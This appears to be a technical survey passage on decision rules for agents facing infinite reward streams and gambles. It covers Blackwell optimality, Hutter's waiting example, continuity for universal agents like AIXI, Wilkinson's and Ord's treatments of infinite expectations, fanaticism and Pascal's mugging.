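Much of this caution is unavoidable, as Allamigeon and colleagues show with a problem that needs an extreme γ. An agent can stay where it is, with no gain or loss, or lose 2W − 1 units to attempt a move along a chain of states. Each move succeeds with probability 1/M, and any failure sends the agent back to the start. At the end of the chain, it receives one unit per step forever.

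With seven states, W = 1 and M = 10, each attempt loses one unit of reward and has a one-in-a-million chance of success. The Blackwell-optimal policy is to keep trying, because the agent will eventually succeed and the endless reward will outweigh any finite loss. But an agent with γ below about 0.999999 will never make the first attempt. In the ten-state version, with the numbers above, the agent will try only if γ is within about 5 × 10⁻²⁰ of one. Standard 64-bit floating-point arithmetic rounds such a γ to exactly one, so a program would need higher precision.

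Running time is another obstacle, because the number of rounds that standard methods need can grow in proportion to 1/(1 − γ). For a single agent, the running time of some exact methods depends instead on the number of digits in γ, and that number grows only in proportion to the number of states when W and M are fixed.

A designer can also aim for less than full Blackwell optimality. In a model without randomness, Allamigeon and colleagues' bound for the limit-discounted criterion grows only with W and the fourth power of the number of states. For 100 states and rewards up to 10, a γ within 6 × 10⁻⁹ of one is enough. Full Blackwell optimality can require a γ much closer to one, even without randomness, because the gap between the worst-case threshold and one shrinks faster than any inverse power of the number of states.

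### Learning which policy is optimal

These calculations assume that the agent knows every reward and probability. *Towards Blackwell Optimality* (Boone and Tuynman, 2025) considers an agent that has to learn them by acting. In the paper's opening example, one policy earns 2 per step plus a one-off gain, and the other earns 2 + θ per step, where θ is unknown and close to zero. The first policy is better if θ is exactly zero, because of the one-off gain, but the second is better if θ is even slightly positive.

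An agent that trusts its estimate of θ will keep making mistakes when θ is zero, because random errors will often make the estimate positive. Boone and Tuynman's algorithm instead treats averages as tied when they differ by less than a tolerance, which it reduces over time. The tolerance after t steps is t to the power −1/4, or 0.1 after 10,000 steps and 0.01 after 100 million. Estimation errors shrink faster, so true ties still look like ties, while any real difference eventually exceeds the tolerance. Boone and Tuynman prove that the probability of recommending a wrong policy tends to zero if the agent can get from every state to every other.

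But the agent may never know that it has reached the right answer. If θ is zero, no finite amount of data can rule out a tiny positive value. Boone and Tuynman prove that an algorithm can stop and certify its answer, at any chosen level of confidence, only if exactly one policy is Bellman optimal. Roughly, a policy is Bellman optimal if the agent cannot improve it by changing its action in any state, judged first by average reward and then by the constant that breaks ties. The same condition applies whether the agent seeks the best average reward or Blackwell optimality.

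For an agent that has to act anyway, the lack of a certificate matters less than the shrinking probability of error. A fixed tolerance can also cause circular preferences. The algorithm limits the damage from these because any given difference between averages eventually counts.

### The agent that waits forever

All of these existence results depend on the model being finite. Hutter gives a simple example of how they can fail when it is infinite. An agent can collect a reward once, at any step k it chooses, and the reward is (k − 1)/k. The reward is 0 at the first step, 1/2 at the second and 2/3 at the third, approaching 1 as k grows. Because the reward depends on the step, the model needs infinitely many states.

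Collecting at step k + 1 instead of step k always brings a little more. Catching-up, Gale's criterion, the limit-discounted criterion and hyperreal sums all rank the later date higher, since they agree with ordinary addition on finite totals. The agent can therefore compare all its options, but none is best because there is always a better one.

An agent with a known last step m collects at step m. As m grows, the agent collects later, and in the limit it never collects and gets nothing, although it could have had almost a full unit. Ranking policies by average reward does not help, because every policy, including waiting forever, has an average reward of zero.

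With discounting, the agent compares (k − 1)/k now with γ × k/(k + 1) one step later. Waiting is better exactly when

k² × (1 − γ) < 1,

so it waits until k reaches 1/√(1 − γ). With γ = 0.99, that is step 10, where collecting 0.9 at once is exactly as good as waiting one more step for 0.909. With γ = 0.9999, the agent collects at step 100 or 101 and receives about 0.99. It also keeps to its plan, because the inequality involves only the current step and γ.

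The optimal policy changes at γ = 1 − 1/k² for every k, so it changes infinitely often as γ approaches 1, and no policy is Blackwell optimal. The discounted agent's reward tends to 1 as γ rises, but its policy tends towards waiting forever, which earns 0. Hutter concludes that one must either fix γ in advance, with no obvious way to choose it, or look at finer terms than the limit. Finer terms cannot help in this example, because each date already gives a lower total than the next.

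### Continuity and universal agents

The same difficulty arises for universal agents, which must handle a vast range of environments. AIXI, the best-known theoretical model of such an agent, considers every computable environment, gives more weight to simpler ones and chooses the policy with the highest expected discounted reward. *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Wyeth and Hutter, 2025) replaces the discounted reward with a utility function that scores entire histories of actions and observations, and proves that an optimal policy exists if this function is continuous.

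Continuity here has a different meaning from the conditions of the same name in earlier sections. It requires that what happens late enough in a history can make only a small difference to its utility. More precisely, for any infinite history, the highest and lowest utilities among all histories that share its first n steps must both approach its own utility as n grows.

In Hutter's example, which Wyeth and Hutter also use, the condition fails only at the history in which the agent waits forever, which has utility 0. For any number of steps, some history that begins with that many steps of waiting has utility almost 1. The highest utility among such histories therefore stays near 1 as the number of steps grows, instead of falling to 0.

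The proof that continuity is enough uses compactness, which here means building a policy one step at a time. Take a sequence of policies whose expected utilities approach the highest possible value. There are finitely many first actions, so infinitely many of these policies share one of them. Among those, infinitely many also respond the same way to each possible first observation, and so on. Following the shared choices gives a policy that matches near-best policies for as many steps as we like. Since later steps matter less and less, its expected utility equals the highest possible value. In the waiting example, the same construction produces the policy of waiting forever, but the last part of the argument fails.

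Discounted sums of bounded rewards are continuous because the total weight on late steps shrinks to zero. Undiscounted totals are continuous only if the environment makes late rewards small, for example by limiting the reward at step t to 2^(−t).

An agent that treats all dates alike cannot have a continuous utility function in general. Suppose utility depends only on rewards and satisfies Strong Pareto and Finite Anonymity. Then a single unit of reward, with none before or after it, has the same positive value at step 10 as at step 10 million. But continuity requires that value to shrink to zero as the unit comes later, because the history matches one with no reward for longer. Continuity, the condition that guarantees an optimal policy, therefore brings back the dictatorship of the present.

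Continuity is sufficient for an optimal policy but not necessary. If the single reward were always 1, waiting forever would still violate continuity, yet collecting the reward at once would be optimal. Finite Markov decision processes also have optimal policies under the limit-discounted criterion, even though that criterion has no date after which rewards stop mattering.

Wyeth and Hutter also note that a policy that maximizes expected utility at the start remains optimal later, except after histories with probability zero. The reason is much the same as for undominated plans under catching-up, since a better continuation would have made a better policy from the start. This argument requires the agent to keep scoring whole histories with the same function.

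An optimal policy may exist even if no program can find it. For some utility functions, Wyeth and Hutter show that a program can produce increasingly tight lower bounds on the highest expected utility but cannot determine how far the current bound is from the true value. Earlier work on AIXI shows that a procedure can approach a policy within any chosen margin of the best by revising its answers as it runs. An actual universal agent would therefore have to use a near-best policy even when a best one exists.

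### Discounting, settling for less or fixing a date

Discounting solves the waiting problem whenever rewards are bounded, and it is fully justified if the discount reflects a real risk that the agent will be stopped. An agent with a 1% chance of being switched off after each step should collect at step 10 or 11 because of that risk alone.

Without such a risk, discounting can make an agent give up much of the available reward, and how much depends on how well γ suits the problem. If the reward at step k were k/(k + 1000), it would still approach 1, but more slowly. An agent with γ = 0.99 would collect at step 91 and receive about 0.08.

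Accepting a near-best policy avoids any preference for earlier rewards. The designer chooses a margin, such as 0.01, and the agent accepts any policy whose total is within that margin of the upper limit. In Hutter's example, the agent can collect at step 100 or later. In the slower version, it has to wait until step 99,000 but then receives 0.99 instead of 0.08.

The designer has to word this rule carefully, because an agent that only checks whether its current plan is good enough may still wait forever. At every step, the plan "wait now and collect later" is within 0.01 of the upper limit. Under a safer rule, the agent collects as soon as the reward on offer is within that margin. It then stops at step 100 without having to remember any earlier plan.

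The method works only if the reward has an upper limit. If collecting at step k earned k units, an agent could always earn more by waiting, with no limit on how much more, so no policy would be near-best. Discounting would still identify a best time to collect, which for γ = 0.99 is step 99 or 100.

The third remedy is to commit to a date in advance. This works even for rewards that grow without limit, since collecting on any date is better than never collecting. But the ranking can't be used to pick the date, because every later date ranks higher. When the date arrives, waiting one more step would still bring more, so the agent has to act against its own ranking to collect. Under catching-up, an agent in a predictable environment never wants to abandon an undominated plan. Here every plan is dominated from the start, so the designer has to make the commitment binding, for example by removing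 the option to wait after a certain step.

For a bounded one-off reward and no risk of stopping, the rule with a margin seems the best of the three, because the designer knows in advance the most the agent can lose. The choice of remedy matters less if waiting delays later rewards. Suppose a new offer begins each time the agent collects. Collecting at step k of every offer then earns an average of (k − 1)/k² per step, which is highest at k = 2. The agent should therefore take half a unit every second step, even without a discount factor or a deadline.

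## From certain streams to gambles over streams

An agent rarely knows which stream an action will produce, so it has to weigh the possible streams by their probabilities. A rule that only orders streams provides no way to do this. Comparing expected totals does not help either, because the mere possibility of an infinite future makes them all infinite or undefined, as Tarsney and Wilkinson point out in *Longtermism in an Infinite World*.

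### Why an order is not enough

Suppose an agent ranks stream A above B and B above C, and must choose between B for certain and a fair coin toss between A and C. Meacham, in *Too Much of a Good Thing*, explains why the ranking does not settle the choice. The agent should toss the coin if A is vastly better than B and C is only slightly worse, but take B if A is only slightly better and C is vastly worse. The agent therefore needs to know how the gap in value between A and B compares with the gap between B and C.

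Discounted sums and long-run averages measure such gaps with real numbers, while catching-up, overtaking and Gale's criterion only rank the streams. The limit-discounted criterion measures finite gaps, such as the lead of 1/2 that (1,0,1,0,...) has over (0,1,0,1,...), but it gives (2,2,2,...) and (3,3,3,...) the same infinite lead over (1,1,1,...).

### Averaging at each date

The most common way to extend a stream rule to gambles is to apply it to each gamble's expected stream, which averages the possible rewards at each date. *Infinite aggregation and risk* (Wilkinson 2020) attributes this method to Frank Arntzenius, Bostrom and Meacham, although their versions differ. Bostrom multiplies hyperreal totals by probabilities, which has much the same effect. Meacham sums differences and presents this method as a rival to Arntzenius's.

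Suppose an agent can either take (1,0,1,0,...) for certain or toss a fair coin that yields (2,2,2,...) on heads and (0,0,0,...) on tails. The gamble's expected stream is (1,1,1,...), so Strong Pareto ranks the gamble higher.

If the chance of (2,2,2,...) is p instead of 1/2, the expected stream is a constant 2p. Catching-up ranks (1,0,1,0,...) above a constant reward of 0.5 and below any larger one, so it ranks the gamble higher exactly when p exceeds 1/4. Wilkinson notes that a rule that ignores the order of dates cannot rank the two options once p falls even slightly below 1/2, because each expected stream is then better than the other at infinitely many dates.

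The theory of Markov decision processes routinely uses expected streams, which have a natural interpretation there. The T-th partial sum is the total the agent can expect to have collected if its run ends at step T.

### A gamble with only bad outcomes

Wilkinson objects that comparing gambles by their expected streams can favour a gamble that is certain to turn out worse. In the main example, humanity can adopt a new energy source that brings a temporary benefit and permanent pollution. The longer the source takes to start working, the longer the benefit lasts. The table shows the change in utility at each date, compared with not using the source.

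| Probability | Date 1 | Dates 2–3 | Dates 4–7 | Dates 8–15 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/2 | 2 | −1/2 | −1/4 | −1/8 |
| 1/4 | 0 | 2 | −1/4 | −1/8 |
| 1/8 | 0 | 0 | 2 | −1/8 |
| 1/16 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| Expected stream | 1 | 1/4 | 1/16 | 1/64 |

The pattern continues, with each block of dates twice as long as the last. In every outcome, the benefit is finite and each later block brings a total loss of one unit, so the losses eventually exceed the benefit. But the expected stream is positive at every date, so the method recommends the energy source.

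This violates what Wilkinson calls *Guaranteed Betterness*, the principle that one gamble is better than another if every possible outcome of the first is better than every possible outcome of the second. It also violates the stronger principle of *Stochastic Dominance*, by which one gamble is at least as good as another if, for every possible outcome, it is at least as likely to produce something at least that good.

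Wilkinson argues that a decision theory should help agents get what they ultimately value, which here means better outcomes overall. A second argument is that the value of a gamble should depend on how good its outcomes are. In the first row of the table, gains and losses cancel over the first seven dates, so a stream with zeros on those dates and the same losses from date 8 onwards is equally good. If we replace every outcome with an equally good one like this, the expected stream has no positive entries, and the method now rejects the energy source.

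Examples of this kind need infinitely many possible outcomes. If a gamble has only finitely many, and catching-up ranks each of them below the same risk-free stream, then after some date none of their totals is ahead of that stream's total, so the expected total isn't either. With infinitely many outcomes, there may be no such date.

A reward-collecting agent could face a similar choice with small, bounded rewards. Suppose it can pay half a unit to enter a game in which it bets one unit on a fair coin at each step and stops as soon as it is one unit ahead. With probability one, it eventually stops and ends up half a unit better off than if it had not played. But each bet has an expected reward of zero, so the expected stream is (−0.5, 0, 0, ...) and the agent declines to play.

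That refusal makes sense if the agent's run might end. After 100 bets, it has a 92% chance of being one unit ahead and an 8% chance of never having been ahead, in which case it is about 11.6 units behind on average. The expected gain from the bets is therefore exactly zero, so the agent loses the entry fee on average. The same is true for any other fixed number of bets, so only an agent that can keep betting forever has a guaranteed profit.

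### Taking expectations of differences

Wilkinson proposes comparing whole outcomes before averaging. The agent picks one possible stream as a baseline, adds up each outcome's differences from it, and takes the expected value of these sums.

For example, compare (1,1,1,...) with an even chance of (2,2,2,1,1,1,...) or (0,0,1,1,1,...). With (1,1,1,...) as the baseline, the gamble gains three units or loses two, for an expected gain of half a unit. In the energy example, the baseline is not using the source, and every outcome differs from it by minus infinity, so the agent rejects the source. The coin-betting agent gains half a unit in every outcome, so it plays.

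When the gaps in value between streams are infinite, Wilkinson uses the stream rule itself to compare their sizes. The agent ranks the possible streams from worst to best and finds the gap between each pair of neighbours. It multiplies the size of each gap by the first gamble's probability of producing a stream above that gap minus the second gamble's, then adds the results.

In the earlier choice between (1,0,1,0,...) and a coin toss, the lower gap is (1,0,1,0,...) and the upper gap is (1,2,1,2,...). Strong Pareto ranks the upper gap higher, so an even chance of gaining it outweighs an even chance of losing the lower one. Under catching-up, the upper gap is better than the lower gap multiplied by any number less than three. The gamble is therefore better whenever the chance of (2,2,2,...) exceeds 1/4, which is also the threshold when comparing expected streams.

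Wilkinson derives the version for finite differences from three conditions: Stochastic Dominance, Separability of Value (adding the same stream to every outcome of both gambles does not change their ranking), and the requirement that gambles with finite expected totals rank by those totals. The version for infinite differences replaces the last condition with two others. The first is Independence (mixing each of two gambles with a third in the same proportions does not change their ranking). The second is that a gamble that yields stream u with probability p, and a stream of zeros otherwise, is exactly as good as p times u for certain.

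The method still depends on the underlying stream rule. If that rule cannot compare the relevant gaps, the agent cannot compare the gambles.

### Hyperreal expected value

An agent that assigns hyperreal totals to streams can multiply those totals by probabilities directly. An even chance of (2,2,2,...) or (0,0,0,...) is worth half of 2ω, which is ω. A one-in-a-million chance of (1,1,1,...), with zeros otherwise, is worth ω/1,000,000. If a gamble has finitely many outcomes, its expected hyperreal total equals the total of its expected stream, which lists the expected utility at each position.

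With infinitely many outcomes, the agent must also decide how to lay out the sum. In the St. Petersburg game, the prize is 2ⁿ with probability 1/2ⁿ, so each possible prize adds exactly one unit to the expected value. Ord goes through the utility levels 1, 2, 3 and so on, adding the contribution of each:

0 + 1 + 0 + 1 + 0 + 0 + 0 + 1 + ...

The partial sum up to level T counts the powers of two up to T, so the expected value is log₂ ω, rounded down. Summing over the coin tosses instead gives 1 + 1 + 1 + ..., which is ω. Both series contain the same positive terms in the same order, but the first has zeros between them. The values differ because a hyperreal sum stops after ω terms, and most of those terms in the first series are zeros. After a million terms, the first sum is 19 and the second is 1,000,000.

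Summing by utility level can even make an improved game look worse. Suppose we add one unit to every prize, so the prizes become 3, 5, 9 and so on. If the ultrafilter makes ω a power of two, the original sum includes the prize of ω, but the new sum leaves out the corresponding prize of ω + 1. The improved game therefore has an infinitesimally lower expected value than the original.

Ord acknowledges the related problem that the method cannot cleanly show that doubling every prize doubles a gamble's value. A possible repair is to order the outcomes from worst to best and integrate their utilities over probability from 0 to 1. If the integral stops 1/ω short of 1, the game is again worth about log₂ ω, and doubling every prize exactly doubles its value.

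These values violate the continuity axiom of expected utility theory, which requires that if B ranks between A and C, some gamble between A and C is exactly as good as B. Let A be (1,1,1,...), B the St. Petersburg game and C (0,0,0,...). A gamble that gives A with probability p and C otherwise is worth pω, which exceeds B's value of log₂ ω for every positive real p. If p = 0, the gamble is worth nothing. Only an infinitesimal probability, log₂ ω divided by ω, would make the gamble exactly as good as B. Ord considers it reasonable either to give up the axiom or to allow infinitesimal probabilities.

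Expected streams violate the axiom too. A chance p of (1,1,1,...) has the expected stream (p,p,p,...), which catching-up ranks above (1000,0,0,...) for every positive p. (The next section asks whether an agent should act on such tiny chances.)

### A price above every prize

Russell and Isaacs (2020) argue in *Infinite Prospects* that no price for the St. Petersburg game can be right. To someone who values money linearly, a version of the game that ends after n tosses, and pays nothing if heads has not come up, is worth n dollars. The full game is better than every such version, so it is worth more than any finite amount. But a price greater than every finite amount is certain to exceed the game's payout, which is always finite, so the game is worth less than any such price. No real, hyperreal or surreal number can therefore be its fair price.

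A hyperreal agent can face this conflict between two available options. The earlier stream with one unit of reward at steps 2, 4, 8, 16 and so on is also worth log₂ ω, rounded down. The agent is therefore indifferent between that stream and a single St. Petersburg prize, even though the stream is certain to yield an infinite total and the prize a finite one.

Ord replies that any finite price would be too low, because some shortened version of the game is worth more. Sparse reward streams naturally have values like log₂ ω, which counts against denying that a guaranteed outcome can have such a value. Ord's best guess is that, in infinite cases, we should give up the principle that a gamble is never worth more than every one of its possible outcomes, though he concedes that this has a drawback.

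Russell and Isaacs show how such a loss can arise. Lin owns a ticket for one St. Petersburg game, and a stranger offers to swap it for a ticket to a second, independent game plus $100. She spends $50 on the journey. When she arrives, she learns that the stranger's ticket has paid $16. The swap would now give her $116, and her own ticket is worth more than any finite amount to her, so she refuses and goes home $50 poorer. She would have refused whatever the stranger's ticket had paid, so she was certain to do worse than if she had stayed at home.

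Ord's reply explains why a finite price would not be better, but it does not prevent this loss. A hyperreal agent would make the same journey and refuse the same swap. It could avoid the loss by committing in advance to swap, although Russell and Isaacs regard this as giving up on decision theory for later choices.

### Better for everyone or better in every outcome

Hong and Russell (2024), in *Paradoxes of Infinite Aggregation*, show that the conflict over expected streams does not depend on adding up utilities. They imagine a hotel with infinitely many guests, divided into a red team and a blue team. Each team consists of cohorts, and cohort n has 2^(n²) members, so the first three cohorts have 2, 16 and 512. The hotel can choose between two games.

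In One Team Wins, the hotel tosses a coin to select a team, then tosses another coin until it lands heads. If heads first appears on toss n, everyone in cohort n of the selected team gets a cake. In Both Teams Can Win, nobody gets a cake if heads appears on the first toss. If heads first appears on toss n + 1, everyone in cohort n of both teams gets a cake.

Each member of cohort n has the same chance of a cake in both games, (1/2)^(n + 1). But One Team Wins always produces more cakes. If heads first appears on toss one, two or three, the total is 2, 16 or 512 cakes, compared with 0, 4 or 32 in the other game. So One Team Wins has a better result however the coins land, even though the two games are equally good for every guest.

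Hong and Russell generalize this example to prove that four principles cannot all be true.

- *Ex Ante Pareto*: a gamble that is at least as good for every person is at least as good overall. This makes Both Teams Can Win at least as good as One Team Wins.
- *Statewise Dominance*: a gamble that has a better outcome in every possible state is better. This makes One Team Wins strictly better.
- *Interpersonal Compensation*: whatever a finite group of people receives, giving some benefit to another finite group instead would be better overall. This replaces the assumption that only the number of cakes matters.
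- *Stochastic Compensation*: if a person gives up a benefit in one event, some benefit in any event that is at least as likely can make up for it. This replaces the assumption that equal chances of a cake are equally good.

Expected streams avoid the contradiction by violating Statewise Dominance. Hong and Russell consider this devastating, because the point of comparing gambles is to achieve better outcomes. Wilkinson's method instead requires giving up Ex Ante Pareto, so a gamble that exposes everyone to a risk of harm can be worse than one that exposes everyone to a larger risk of the same harm. Hong and Russell also note that Wilkinson does not prove that the principles behind the method are consistent.

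Someone who rejects Stochastic Compensation can ignore outcomes that seem too far-fetched, such as very long runs of tails, while still counting others that are equally unlikely. But suppose a guest's chance of one cake in One Team Wins depends on a run of tails just short enough to count. This view can rank that chance above a chance twice as high of a hundred cakes, if the larger prize depends on a slightly longer run.

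The remaining option is to reject Interpersonal Compensation. One way is to give people different weights with a finite sum, which makes some people count for far less than others. Another is to refuse to weigh one person's gain against another's loss, but then almost no realistic choices can be compared.

The drawbacks change if we replace the guests with the time steps of a single agent. Unequal weights are then ordinary discounting, which is impatient but not unfair to anyone. Ex Ante Pareto also loses its appeal to fairness, because no separate person bears the risk at each step, but the argument about stopping still supports it. If cakes are units of reward and the run ends on a fixed date, both games give the agent the same expected total, even though one would certainly yield more in an endless run.

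### When the expectation does not exist

Even when every outcome has a finite total, the expected total can be undefined. A standard example is the Pasadena game, in which the player tosses a coin until it lands heads. If this takes n tosses, the player wins 2ⁿ/n units when n is odd and loses that amount when n is even. Multiplying each payoff by its probability gives the series

1 − 1/2 + 1/3 − 1/4 + ...

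In this order, the series converges to about 0.69. But its positive terms alone sum to infinity and its negative terms to minus infinity, so rearranging the terms can produce any total.

Wilkinson (2026), in *The Unexpected Value of the Future*, argues that real choices may have this problem. In one speculative model, life spreads into isolated clusters that reproduce and die out independently, and each is at least as likely to reproduce as to die out. The average value of a year in a cluster may be positive or negative. Wilkinson approximates the total value v with a gamble called the Aquila game, which has probability density

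a / (b + |v|^1.5),

where a and b are positive constants. Very large gains and losses remain so likely that both sides of the expectation are infinite. If an agent gives this model any positive probability, the expectation of the whole future is undefined, whatever other models it considers.

Wilkinson tests extensions of expected value theory on five kinds of choice. The agent may change nothing, add a guaranteed benefit now, make a good future more likely than a bad one, raise the chance of survival, or combine several of these changes.

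*Relative Expectation Theory*, which Mark Colyvan first proposed, compares two gambles at matching points in their distributions. With a gamble's outcomes ordered from worst to best, let v(P) be the utility a fraction P of the way through the distribution. For gambles a and b, the theory integrates vₐ(P) − v_b(P) from P = 0 to P = 1 and ranks a above b if the result is positive. This works for the first three choices but fails when the chance of survival changes, because the theory cannot compare the Aquila game with a certain outcome of zero.

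Kenny Easwaran's *Weak Expectation Theory* values a gamble at the amount its average payoff would settle on if the gamble were played many times. It fails in all five cases, because the average payoff from the Aquila game never settles.

Wilkinson's own proposal, *Invariant Value Theory*, cuts off equal shares of probability at both ends of the distribution and then shrinks the cut-offs. The value of a gamble is

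lim ∫ v(P) dP, from P = ε to P = 1 − ε, as ε → 0.

Any symmetric gamble is then worth the value at its centre, so the Aquila game is worth 0, and adding s units to every outcome makes it worth s. But the limit may be infinite if good futures are more likely than bad ones, so Wilkinson applies the same cut-offs to the difference between two gambles, vₐ(P) − v_b(P). This version handles all five cases.

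The theory violates Independence, so mixing two gambles with the same third gamble can change their ranking. The cut-offs may also seem arbitrary. Wilkinson replies that only equal cut-offs give every symmetric gamble the value at its centre. This is a good reason to treat gains and losses alike, but the theory still violates Independence.

Another option is to make the agent sensitive to risk by giving it a utility function that flattens out for very large gains and losses. Wilkinson illustrates this with a square root, but the expected square root of the gains in the Aquila game is still infinite. A cube root gives a finite expectation.

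The cluster model can be much easier for an agent that averages at each date. If clusters are exactly as likely to reproduce as to die out, their expected number stays constant, and so does the expected value at each date. The agent can compare such constant streams with any of the rules in this report. However, this population will eventually die out with probability one. Every outcome then has a finite total, while the expected stream has an infinite total unless good and bad years average out to zero. The agent therefore values the gamble above every outcome it can produce, as in the St. Petersburg game.

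### What each rule still needs

The stream rules need different additions before an agent can use them under uncertainty.

| Stream rule | What the agent must add |
|---|---|
| Discounting | Ordinary expected value, if rewards are bounded |
| Average reward | Expected value of the averages, and a score for streams that have no average |
| Catching-up, overtaking or Gale's criterion | A choice between expected streams and expected differences |
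| Limit-discounted criterion or average overtaking | The same choice, although these rules already measure finite differences |
| Hyperreal sums | A way to lay out sums over infinitely many outcomes, and a policy for values that depend on the ultrafilter |

Discounting needs the fewest extra assumptions to cover gambles because, when rewards are bounded and the weights have a finite sum, the discounted sum of expected rewards equals the expected discounted sum. If rewards are unbounded, a St. Petersburg prize at the first step alone makes the expected discounted total infinite.

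For catching-up and the limit-discounted criterion, expected streams are the better choice if the agent could be switched off on a date that does not depend on its luck, because their partial sums are then the expected totals it will collect. Expected differences are better suited to an agent that is certain to run forever, because it will eventually receive any guaranteed improvement.

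## Tiny chances of vast or endless reward

An agent that compares gambles by their expected streams, without discounting, will give up any finite reward for the slightest chance of an endless one.

Philosophers call this kind of preference *fanaticism*. *In defense of fanaticism* (Wilkinson 2020) defines it without infinite prizes: for any probability above zero and any finite value v, some finite value V is so large that getting V with that probability is better than getting v for certain. In Wilkinson's main example, a donor can use $2,000 either to prevent one death from malaria for certain or to fund research on computing with positronium, an exotic form of matter. The research has a tiny chance of eventually leading to infinitely many blissful lives, and expected value theory favours it even if that chance is one in 10¹⁰⁰.

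### Pascal's wager and the coin toss

In Pascal's wager, the prize is salvation, which has infinite utility, and "wagering for God" means living in a way that fosters belief. If God exists with probability p, the expected utility of wagering for God is infinity times p plus a finite amount, which is infinite for every positive p. Wagering against God has finite expected utility.

In *Waging War on Pascal's Wager*, Hájek grants the premises and shows that the conclusion still doesn't follow. Someone could toss a coin and wager for God only if it lands heads. Half of infinity is infinity, so this has the same expected utility as wagering outright, and so does wagering only after winning a lottery. Someone who ignores the argument and goes for a beer still has some chance of ending up a believer, so going for a beer has infinite expected utility too. Every action has the same value, and the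 argument gives no reason to prefer any of them.

Hyperreal values remove this problem. If the prize is worth ω, a chance p of it is worth pω, so a coin toss for the prize is worth half as much as the prize itself. Expected streams give the same ranking without hyperreals. If the prize is (1,1,1,...), the coin toss has the expected stream (½,½,½,...), which Strong Pareto ranks below the prize.

The repair doesn't quite fit Pascal's view that nothing could be better than salvation, because ω + 1 is greater than ω. But a reward-collecting agent should prefer (2,1,1,...) to (1,1,1,...), so this is not a drawback for such an agent.

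Fanaticism remains, however, because a millionth of ω is still greater than every finite number. Ord acknowledges this and guesses that the solution is to limit how demanding morality can be, so that people may sometimes choose an option that is not the best. This helps a person more than it helps a designer, who would still have to write a rule for when the agent may pass up the best option.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Pascal's Wager* mention another reply, which is to give the prize an infinitesimal probability. A 500/ω chance of winning ω units is worth only 500 units. But an agent that starts with an infinitesimal probability can hardly ever raise it above an infinitesimal. Each piece of evidence multiplies the odds by some factor, and if those factors are finite, the odds remain infinitesimal after any finite number of observations.

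The notes also discuss rival sources of infinite reward, including a God who punishes those who wager for him. For an agent with hyperreal values, a chance p of gaining one unit per step forever, combined with a chance q of losing one unit per step forever, is worth (p − q)ω. The decision then depends on which of two tiny probabilities is larger, and the agent may have almost no evidence about either.

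### One gamble under every rule

Suppose an agent can collect 1,000 units now, or take a gamble with a one-in-a-million chance of yielding one unit at every step forever, starting now. The gamble's expected payoff is a millionth of a unit per step, so its expected total after T steps is T/1,000,000, which reaches 1,000 at step one billion.

| Rule | Value of 1,000 units now | Value of the gamble | When the agent gambles |
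|---|---|---|---|
| Geometric discounting | 1,000 | 0.000001/(1 − γ) | Only if 1 − γ is below one in a billion |
| Quadratic discounting at age k, as reward per step | 1,000/(k + 1) | 0.000001 | Once it is about a billion steps old |
| Average reward | 0 | 0.000001 | Always, at any positive probability |
| Catching-up, overtaking and Gale's criterion | 1,000 at every date T | T/1,000,000 at date T | Always, because the gamble stays ahead after step one billion |
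| Limit-discounted criterion | 1,000 | 0.000001/(1 − γ), which grows without limit as γ tends to one | Always |
| Hyperreal sums | 1,000 | ω/1,000,000 | Always |

For an agent with γ = 0.99, the gamble is worth a ten-thousandth of a unit. Under quadratic discounting, whether the agent accepts depends on its age. It starts accepting after about 32 years at one step per second, or after less than 12 days at a thousand steps per second.

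Under the undiscounted rules, a smaller chance of reward only delays the step at which the gamble's expected total takes the lead. With a chance of one in 10¹⁰⁰, that happens around step 10¹⁰³, and the agent still accepts. Comparing expected differences instead of expected streams gives the same answers here because the gamble has only two outcomes.

If the discount represents a risk of stopping, the geometric agent is right to refuse the gamble unless it expects to run for more than a billion steps. But suppose the agent doesn't know the risk and considers every value between zero and one equally likely. Its expected lifetime is then infinite, as an earlier section showed, and the gamble's expected total after T steps is about a millionth of the natural logarithm of T. This total grows without limit, so catching-up still recommends the gamble, even though the total passes 1,000 only at a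 step whose number has about 434 million digits.

This verdict follows from two simpler ones. An undiscounted agent would give up 1,000 units for a guaranteed millionth of a unit at every later step. If it also values a one-in-a-million chance of a unit the same as a guaranteed millionth, it must take the gamble. Someone who accepts the guaranteed trade but rejects the gamble is therefore objecting to how the agent treats risk, not to its patience.

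A limit on the reward per step also restricts what the agent will risk. Suppose the can-collecting robot is certain to earn 0.5 cans per step and no policy can earn more than one. It would not give up all its future cans for less than a 50% chance of the maximum. But it would give up any finite number of cans for a one-in-a-million chance of a higher average.

### A mugger with finite powers

*Pascal's mugging* (Bostrom 2009) shows that the problem also arises with finite prizes. An unarmed mugger asks Pascal for his wallet and promises to repay him by magic the next day. The wallet holds 10 livres, which Pascal values as much as one happy day. Pascal thinks there is a one-in-10-quadrillion chance that the mugger has magical powers and will keep his promise. The mugger offers 1,000 quadrillion extra happy days, so Pascal can expect to gain 100 happy days in exchange for one, and he hands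 over the wallet. Eliezer Yudkowsky had already named the problem in a blog post.

Pascal makes a promising reply early in the dialogue, when the mugger is still offering money. He thinks he has a one-in-1,000 chance of getting 100 livres back but a much lower chance of getting 20,000. If an agent's probability of receiving N units never exceeds 1/N, no such promise has an expected value above one unit. The mugger succeeds only because he can raise his offer faster than Pascal's probability falls.

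Dismissing the mugger as a liar doesn't solve the general problem either. In *Pascal's Mugger Strikes Again*, a stranger in a pub asks for a pint, citing plausible facts about the long-term future and the tiny chance that an everyday action will affect it.

### Rewards that outgrow their probabilities

A universal agent has difficulty lowering the probability of large promises. It typically uses a Solomonoff-style prior, which favours environments with short programs, and short programs can describe enormous numbers. Suppose ten extra bits of code change a promise of N units into a promise of 2 to the power N. Each such change divides the probability by about 1,000, but the first raises a promise of 100 units to a number with 31 digits, and the second raises it to a number too long to write out.

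De Blanc proves a formal version of this idea. Suppose that the agent gives every computable environment a positive probability, and that a program can calculate a positive lower bound on that probability from the environment's code. Suppose also that utility depends only on the agent's perceptions and is "computably unbounded" from above, meaning that, for any target, a program can find a finite string of perceptions that guarantees at least that much utility. Then the expected utility of every policy is either infinite or undefined. If utility is also computably unbounded from below, every policy's expected utility is undefined.

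The proof uses a function that grows faster than any program can calculate. List all programs and let B(n) be the largest number that any of the first n outputs, ignoring those that never halt. For every computable function f, B(n) exceeds f(n) infinitely often. Otherwise, adding a constant to f would give a computable function that is always at least as large as B. A program could then find its own position m in the list and output a number larger than B(m), contradicting the definition of B.

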